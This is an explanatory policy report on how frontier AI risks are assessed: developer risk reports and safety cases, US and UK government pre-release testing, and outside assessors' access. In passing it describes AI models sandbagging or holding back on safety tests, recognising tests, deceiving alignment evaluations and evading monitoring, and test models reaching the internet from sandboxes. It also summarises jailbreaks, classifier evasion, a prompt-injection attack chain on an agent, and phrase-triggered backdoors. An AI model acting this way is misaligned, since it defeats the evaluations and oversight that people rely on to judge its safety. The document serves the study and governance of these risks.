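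The last step is a written report, which OpenAI prepares for each model its legal framework covers. It publishes details in system cards. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs updating. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it considers the model at least similarly safe, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The third exception seems hard to defend, since people may keep using the old model after its successor appears.

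Anthropic's risk reports cover several models at once, including some unreleased ones. They are meant to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The August 2026 report has chapters on misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter also describes how Anthropic monitors internal use and reviews models before internal deployment, and it includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might spot a gap in the argument, but its approval is weak evidence when the question is whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

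In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz liked that Anthropic estimates both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that its competitors' models exist. He found it odd that the main threat models leave out cyberattacks. He also noted that the report covered events only up to 15 July, which he now considers a long delay.

### Who writes it, who challenges it and who signs

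At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying with California's law, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The subsidiary's own board oversees the risks.

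It is less clear who does the underlying work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they write that they used to be able to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right about the fear, it would weaken the assessments, because challenging them internally takes people who know the details and are willing to object.

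Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team raises objections to the company's own risk assessments. Anthropic (2025) asked this team and METR to review a trial report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and published both reviews. For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also has a policy that lets staff report breaches of its scaling policy and protects them against retaliation.

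Under the 2025 versions of the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic (2026) notes in its history of the policy that the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a risk report since April 2026. Mowshowitz writes that it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic nevertheless commissioned a review from METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

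At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before a model that has reached a critical level becomes generally available. So staff at all three companies can challenge an assessment, but the final decision belongs to people who are also responsible for the company's success.

### How to build a safety case

Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe, and they have a long history in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI, but admits that matching the rigor of those industries is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

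The developer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims until tests or records can support each one, and then looks for the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model to write the code that will train the next model. It claims that the model won't insert a harmful flaw into that code undetected during the next three months. It argues that human reviewers and monitoring software would catch any attempt. As evidence, it tells the model to hide flaws in 200 pieces of code, and the reviewers and software catch 198 of them.

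The assumption most likely to fail is that the model tried its best. A model that deliberately held back could produce the same result. Even if it did try, a 1% miss rate could be too high when the model writes thousands of pieces of code a week and needs only one flaw to go undetected.

Anthropic's August report makes a much longer argument of this kind. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, breaks the argument down by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as the product of three probabilities. These are roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. For severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, the post reports that Anthropic rates the first "very low" and the third "somewhat low". It finds no rating for the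 second.

Multiplying probabilities like this can make the risk look too small. If the first were 2%, the third were 20%, and such a model were certain to try to cause harm, the risk would come out at 0.4%. But a model that is good enough at deception to pass Anthropic's alignment tests may well be good enough to evade its monitoring too. If it always evaded the monitoring, the risk would be 2%, five times as high. This may be why the post treats Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities as the most important one. If that claim is wrong, several of the others become doubtful too.

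The "very low" rating has a similar problem. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judges that two of these arguments, each taken separately, make hidden misalignment of this kind "unlikely", and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Models that recognise tests could undermine at least the arguments based on earlier models and alignment tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

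Anthropic said it called the 2025 trial a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had reached a predetermined level of safety. A safety case fails if it doesn't show that a system is safe enough, but a risk report can show a higher risk than expected and still serve its purpose. That makes it easier for a developer to write the report honestly, but also easier to publish it without changing anything.

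### What an outsider needs in order to check the result

The conclusion and the average scores are not enough for anyone who wants to check a developer's work. An outsider needs at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, the tools it had and whether its safeguards were on.
- The effort that went into drawing out the model's abilities, such as the number of attempts, the hours of expert work and the computing power. OpenAI treats the result of a single effort as a lower bound on what a model can do, so readers have to know how hard the testers tried.
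- Negative results, which include tests that found no danger, tests that did not work, and findings that count against the conclusion. Without them, a developer could run ten tests and report the three that went well.
- Known incidents, including near misses and failures of safeguards that led to no known harm.
- The place and approximate length of each redaction, and the reason for it. A company may need to hide a method of making weapons or a security weakness, but an outsider should be able to tell this apart from an embarrassing result.

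Anthropic's August report shows why incidents belong on the list. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractors' conversations, a total of 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). An outsider testing the public version of Claude would have found the filters working normally.

When a developer redacts parts of its report, it helps if a reviewer sees the full text and states publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. The reviewer also needs access to some of the records behind the report. For example, METR received some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research, and could compare them with Anthropic's conclusion.

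Public documentation usually contains much less than this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic project, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may come from new questions and the addition of several companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

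Documentation is also poor for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it examined, and no information about third-party testing for 23. These figures measure disclosure. Some of the companies may have run tests without publishing them, but an outsider can't tell which ones did.

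### How much of the work to leave with the developer

The best argument for leaving most of the assessment with the developer is that it knows more about its models than outsiders do. This advantage may be growing. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested and, as Bengio and colleagues add, exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes records of how models behave in real use more valuable, and the developer holds those records.

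A developer can also act faster than an outside assessor. Anthropic published its own incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and it needed no contract or security clearance to begin the work. OpenAI's monitoring caught the September incident within minutes. An outside team visiting once a quarter could have studied the logs afterwards, but it could not have intervened.

The argument from cost is plausible but has less evidence behind it. A second organisation would have to hire scarce specialists and rebuild test systems that the developer already has. By one estimate, a public body might need hundreds of staff for AI audits. But companies don't publish what their own assessments cost, and the saving may be smaller than it looks because somebody still has to check the developer's work.

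The main argument against relying on a developer's own assessment is the conflict of interest, and developers' documents support it. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. The reasoning may be right, but it means a competitor's behaviour can affect how much risk Anthropic accepts. Anthropic also writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments are adequate.

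There is less evidence that conflicts of interest have distorted particular findings, and some findings went against the companies' interests. OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, which brought stricter requirements. Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the gap in its filters. These examples are limited evidence in the developers' favour, because outsiders can't tell how many unwelcome findings a company may have withheld. The gap in the filters also shows that even people with good access to the records may not notice a problem quickly.

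All this favours dividing the work between developers and outsiders, but Swaminathan and Danks argue that when separate departments or firms handle development, testing and security, some duties can end up with nobody. If the finished system turns out to be biased, the testers can say that they didn't build it, the developers can say that their job was only to build a working model, and both may be describing their instructions truthfully.

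Swaminathan and Danks apply this to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These functions don't correspond to the units that build AI systems, so a company can adopt the whole framework without anyone taking charge of a particular risk. They propose that the units sign "joint accountability agreements" that specify, among other things, who is responsible for what, which standards apply, who monitors the work, and what happens when someone breaks the agreement or leaves.

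Anthropic's three incidents suggest how this could matter in safety testing. The models reached the internet from test environments that third parties had supplied. Checking that such an environment is sealed could be the job of the supplier, the team running the test, or the developer's security staff, and each could reasonably assume that another had done it, so an agreement would have to make one of them responsible. Swaminathan and Danks acknowledge that their proposal needs a good deal of trust and openness, which competitors may not have, and that it works only if the parties are willing to hold one another to the agreement.

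## Setting up government testing before release

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law requiring developers to provide unreleased models for testing. Government evaluators get models because developers agree to provide them, so developers and evaluators have to agree on which version will be tested, how long the evaluators will have it, and whether they can test it again after release.

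### The agreements with the US centre

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers.

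CAISI, which replaced the institute in 2025, renegotiated these agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI, so a developer could in theory deal with one office instead of several.

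The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says their purposes include voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of international competition in AI. The second purpose has little to do with whether a model is safe to release, and it gives the government a reason to want access even to models that nobody thinks are dangerous.

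Testers need the version of the model that the public will get, as well as the versions with reduced or no safeguards that developers often provide. Only the public version shows how hard it would be for a criminal to get the help that the other versions give.

Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. If a model fails a classified test, the developer's engineers may find out that it failed but lack the clearance to find out why.

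Testing after release is useful because a new tool, a connection to a web browser or a changed filter can create a weakness that did not exist when the government first tested the system.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot of work for a small office, but the total includes evaluations done after release, and an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon with one benchmark to a month of attacks by specialists. So the total doesn't show how many models the government tested thoroughly while the developer could still change its plans.

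The centre can work with private firms on some of its tests, which lets a small public body cover more subjects. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI published in October to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

The May agreements were a change of direction for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Axios linked the change to growing worries about powerful models, especially Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had advanced hacking abilities. A day before the announcement, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering a different plan, in which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Less than a month later, the president gave an intelligence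 agency inside the Pentagon a leading role in testing.

### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a second route to government testing, alongside CAISI's agreements. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to design the process. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST had only a consulting role.

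The process begins with a classified benchmark that agencies use to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They must set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term further, so the classified threshold alone determines which models are covered. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Next, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold for designation. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The list doesn't include NIST or CAISI, although CAISI had the testing agreements.

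If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who receive it before the public does. The government's access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Partners get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get this kind of help. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software could help the hospital fix it before criminals have the same model. But early access is only useful if the partner has staff who can act on what the model finds, and a rural hospital may not have them.

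Finally, a clause rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so officials can't use that section to forbid a release. The clause doesn't reduce the government's powers under other laws.

In June, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) later reported that the White House had been able to preview the abilities of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick. On 26 June, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners that the administration had approved, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity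 review*.

The agencies had not yet finished the classified benchmark, and OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 as below its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted the limits anyway, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Altman told employees that he would work with the government on a more sustainable approach. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had good reason to agree because a competitor had just withdrawn two models.

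The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the order to have a similar effect. Once most large developers take part in a voluntary scheme, customers and courts may start to treat participation as the normal standard of care and see a company that stays out as reckless. The Congressional Research Service, however, worries that a developer could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, or that 30 days could be too short to find the risks.

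Both could be right about different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the government's goodwill in many ways, and the events of June suggest that they will usually cooperate. A developer that has fewer ties to Washington, or that wants to publish its model's weights quickly, has less to lose by refusing, and the order does least about developers like these.

### An imagined release on the calendar

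The following invented dates show how the steps could fit together for a US developer that wants to release a model with strong hacking abilities in early 2027.

| Date | What happens | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered and gives the agencies a copy | None |
| 5–19 January | The agencies run the classified benchmark, and the NSA director designates the model | None |
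| 20 January–18 February | The government tests the model, and the two sides choose the trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| 19 February | The partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems | None |
| 15 March | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The process takes ten weeks, and the order limits only 30 days of it. The agencies could take a month to decide on the designation while the developer waits for an answer. The developer could also release the model to the public on 20 February, leaving the partners one day to fix anything.

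The 30 days apply only to models that the NSA director has already designated, so they don't cover the benchmark testing that the director needs before deciding. In the example, the agencies get a copy for this testing on 4 January, so the government has the model for more than six weeks before the partners do. A developer might prefer to run the tests itself, but that would be difficult if the test questions are classified.

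Suppose that on 15 February, with only three days left in the testing window, the testers find a way around the safeguards that lets the model attack hospital networks. The developer needs a few days to change the safeguards, and then the testers need time to check the new version. The order has no rule about extending the window, retesting a repaired model, or deciding how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. A good agreement would cover all three, since testing is most likely to run late when the testers have found a problem.

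None of this covers biological or chemical weapons. Tests for those would take place under the developer's separate agreement with CAISSI, ideally also in January, so that both sets of results were available before the release date was set. The developer would have to coordinate the two sets of tests or persuade the agencies to do so.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working process. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. The tests would measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced US models, but the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had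 broken into other companies' systems during tests.

The White House met companies the next day to discuss the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it had no plan to publish the document and would share the details only with companies taking part. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies. It objects that the framework, judging by leaks, leaves out many of the main AI safety concerns. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

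There are good reasons to keep some of the testing details secret. Developers could train a model on published questions or aim just below a published threshold. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses in computer systems the NSA knows about, or which kinds of attack worry it most.

These reasons apply to the tests and perhaps to the exact threshold, but much less well to the rest of the framework, such as who receives the model, what happens if the developer disputes a result, or how long the government keeps its copy. Section 3 uses the word "classified" for the benchmarking process, not for the voluntary framework for working with developers, so the order did not require the administration to keep the whole framework private.

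The secrecy also creates problems for developers. As Ropes & Gray notes, a company may not know in advance whether its model will cross a classified threshold, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. A start-up that wants to plan a release would have to join the process to find out how it works. Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate, because they would be handing their models to an American intelligence agency.

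The government could publish its testing procedure and a general description of its threshold while keeping the questions classified. OpenAI similarly describes its Critical level for cybersecurity without publishing every test behind it. Outsiders would be unable to check individual decisions, but they could check whether the process was sensible.

The secrecy extends beyond the framework. Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

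### Separating the standard from the decision

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous, since it refers to determining "the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director. Liu takes this to cover both setting the threshold and designating particular models, but it could mean only one of them.

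If Liu is right, the arrangement could fail in two ways. The benchmark might measure real hacking ability poorly, so that a dangerous model scores below the threshold and nobody has reason to look again. Or the director might apply a good benchmark inconsistently, for instance by designating one company's model but not a competitor's similar one. With the tests, threshold and results all classified, outsiders would have trouble noticing either failure.

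Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit research organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. The centres already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as the government does when it approves cloud computing services after an outside assessment.

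Having a second team check the first team's tests would add time and expense, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already have government contracts. It seems a good way to catch technical errors. The second team might find that the first gave the model too few attempts, or left out a tool that a real attacker would have used.

The centres would be a weaker check on the government's own interests, because the Defense Department would choose them and pays for much of their work, and the NSA belongs to the same department. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. If that usefulness affected the NSA's decisions, an assessor that depends on the department might be reluctant to complain. The centres are independent of the developers, but they would be properly independent of the NSA only if someone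 other than the Defense Department appointed them.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, based on what a partner does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, so an organisation that is turned down cannot tell whether the decision was fair. The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a bank with early access to the best model can repair its systems before other banks can, and may also learn how to use the model in its business. Published criteria would not need to reveal anything about the classified tests, which makes this the easier of Liu's two proposals to adopt.

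The administration has since added another outside check, but on companies rather than the NSA. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on deadlines, including one to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Those auditors could find faults in a developer's safety work, but the reported terms do not call for them to review the government's own standard.

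### How Britain gets access

UK AISI's access is voluntary too. In 2025 the British government signed general memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which do not legally oblige either company to provide a particular model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. This funding helps the institute offer something in return for access, because companies may welcome free testing by specialists they would struggle to hire.

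The institute tests how much models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, how well they can act on their own, and how well their safeguards resist attack. It has also developed Inspect, a free software toolkit that other evaluators can use to build and run tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

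According to the same report, the institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours to find one in another model released six months later. Seven hours is not much for a determined terrorist group, but it would put off many casual users. A pass or fail result would have been less useful here, because both models failed and the improvement showed only in the time it took to break them.

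The American and British institutes worked as partners for a while. They agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, and later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Joint testing saves the developer from explaining its model twice and lets each team check the other's results, but it depends on good relations between the two governments.

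### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head is one of the officials the NSA director consults under the June order.

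Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute that month. In its announcement, the company said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add more partners, including some abroad. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that the White House request also applied to these models. British testers could use a model as ordinary customers after its public release, but they would have missed the chance to influence that release and would need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

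A senior US official gave two reasons for the policy: the developers are American companies, and the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also mentions the second reason. The official added that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

The second reason has some merit. A model that can find flaws in widely used software becomes a little more dangerous each time another organisation gets a copy or an account, and the software's owners need time to fix the flaws. But UK AISI would add little to this danger if it tested the model in secure conditions, especially when dozens of US organisations already had access. Keeping the model from British testers protects American systems slightly, but many of the affected systems also run in Britain, and their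 operators there don't get the same warning.

The claim about a long-standing policy is harder to assess. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 earlier, when access was similarly restricted. That test could be consistent with the policy if the US had already finished its own tests, but it isn't consistent with a general rule that British testers must wait until a model is widely available.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the US government, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. The following month, the Mythos 5.2 system card again included British results, which supports the report.

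Three large models came out in September without the usual British testing, although only 17 days passed between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. Britain lost access because of a request from the US government, not because of any change in its own laws, staff or relationship with the developers. Its agreements with the companies could not prevent this, so an agreement between the two governments would protect access better.

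The imagined calendar suggests what such an agreement might contain. If the US treated UK AISI as a trusted partner, the institute would get the model on 19 February, 24 days before public release. That would be enough time for useful tests, although the developer could shorten it by releasing the model earlier. If both institutes started on 20 January, they would have almost eight weeks and could divide the work between them. The US might still want to keep some classified tests to itself, but the British team could run others at the same time.

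### What joint testing has found

In their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the two institutes found that publicly known jailbreaks could usually get past the model's built-in safeguards. The warning was useful but unsurprising, because other models at the time had similar weaknesses. The 2025 results are more interesting because by then the testers were working with the developers to fix the weaknesses they found.

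In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI used this access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

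OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI combined the flaws with a method of tricking the AI model, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

This case is good evidence that government testers should have broad skills. Specialists in ordinary computer security might have found the flaws and agreed they were harmless, while AI specialists might have tricked the model without realising how much an attacker could do next. CAISI found the danger because it had both kinds of knowledge and had taken the time to understand the whole system.

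UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by trying to bypass them. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, a version of the model that would not refuse requests, and access to the internal reasoning of the software that monitors conversations. The institute could also switch individual safeguards on and off. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its software, its policies and the classifiers that detect harmful content in response.

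Testers who can switch safeguards off one at a time can find weaknesses that one good safeguard would otherwise hide. If a model has three layers of protection and an attack fails, a tester who sees only the final refusal can't tell which layer stopped it or whether the other two failed completely.

Anthropic had the institutes test several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons. The testers found ways to mislead the classifiers with false context, disguise harmful requests, and improve attacks automatically until one succeeded. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that attack. A redesign takes longer than a patch but can stop many related attacks.

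OpenAI's one business day is the only firm repair time in the two accounts, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical. The flaws fixed in that time were ordinary software flaws with a clear remedy. Attacks that mislead a classifier are harder to fix, because a slightly different disguise may still work after each repair. The developers also wrote the accounts themselves, and they had an incentive to describe the problems they had solved rather than those they had not.

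The successes mostly concern security flaws and safeguards, where a tester can demonstrate an attack and the developer can block it. If testers find that a model contains too much knowledge about viruses, the developer can add filters, restrict access or delay the release, but it can seldom remove the knowledge in a day. So the 2025 accounts are strong evidence that government testing can improve safeguards. Neither institute can forbid a release, and the accounts are much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if testers found that a model was too dangerous to release.

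### Testing models whose makers do not cooperate

A government may also want to test a model from a company that has no agreement with it. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI downloaded them and ran the models on its own servers without needing the company's help. It compared them with US models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks.

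AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks than agents built on leading US models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also found that the best US models performed better than DeepSeek's, most clearly on software engineering and cyber tasks.

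When a model's weights are published, testers don't need the developer's permission to remove the safeguards, retrain the model or repeat a test as often as they like. The developer also can't watch them or withdraw access. A government without working relationships with developers may therefore find such a model easier to examine thoroughly than one that a company offers only through a website.

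However, the testers get the model only after everyone else can download it, and nobody can recall those copies if the testers later find a danger. They also don't have the developer's records or help from its staff, so if the model does badly on a task, they can't always tell whether it lacks the ability or they set it up wrongly. If the weights are not public, they have to use the service as ordinary customers do, with its filters on, and the company can close their account.

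The DeepSeek results also came from an agency with an interest in the outcome. CAISI's work includes assessing foreign competition, and Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead. That doesn't make the results wrong, and other researchers can rerun much of the DeepSeek testing because the models' weights are public. An evaluation of an unreleased model, even one by a friendly government, is harder to check because researchers first need the developer to give them access.

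## Giving outside assessors access to models and records

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test it. The model seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo worried that it might have recognised that it was being tested. A few more weeks of the same testing might not have resolved this concern. Other evidence could have helped, such as records of how the model behaved when Anthropic's staff gave it real work.

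*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what an assessor can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the work can last. It finds that outside assessors often get too little of all three.

### What each kind of access can answer

Most outside testers get some of the first three kinds of access in this table and little of the rest.

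| Access | Questions it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How does the product treat its users? How hard is it to get harmful help from it? | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Queries without safeguards | What could the model do for somebody who got past its safeguards? | Whether the testers drew out everything it can do |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail at a task, refuse it or hold back? Did it suspect a test? | Anything the model worked out without writing it down |
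| Fine-tuning | Could further training bring out a hidden ability or undo the safety training? | How likely anyone is to do this |
| Model internals | Does the model register something it does not mention, such as a test? | What a given reading means, which researchers often dispute |
| Training records | What dangerous material did the model learn from? Did it see the test questions? | What the model can do with what it learned |
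| Interviews with staff | Why did the developer choose these tests? Which ones went wrong? | Whether the records support the answers |

Testers call the first three kinds black-box access, because they can see only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the answer. Grey-box access is anything in between.

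Even a little grey-box access can save a lot of testing. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question 100 times in a row might still answer it once in every 2,000 attempts, which matters if a criminal can keep asking. An assessor who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate such a rate from far fewer queries.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the assessor chooses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Testing a model this way matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, when someone might steal them, or when customers can fine-tune the model themselves.

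Assessors can learn things from training records and interviews that they can't learn from testing the finished model. For example, a good test score means very little if the developer trained the model on the test questions, and the best place to check for this is the training data. In an interview, an engineer might mention a test that the team abandoned because its results made no sense. The assessor should then ask for the records of that test, because the engineer may have forgotten details and may want the release to go ahead.

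Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels. The first gives black-box access and minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. The second adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. The third gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. They match the levels to three phrases in the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

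The levels give developers and assessors a common vocabulary, but choosing between them is partly circular. Someone, usually the developer using its own tests, has to judge how capable a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may examine it. A model with an undiscovered ability could therefore get the lightest examination.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based on queries alone cannot be rigorous. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble. A single bad answer is enough to prove that a model can misbehave, but auditors can't rule out misbehavior however many good answers they collect. They tend to miss unusual failures, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase.

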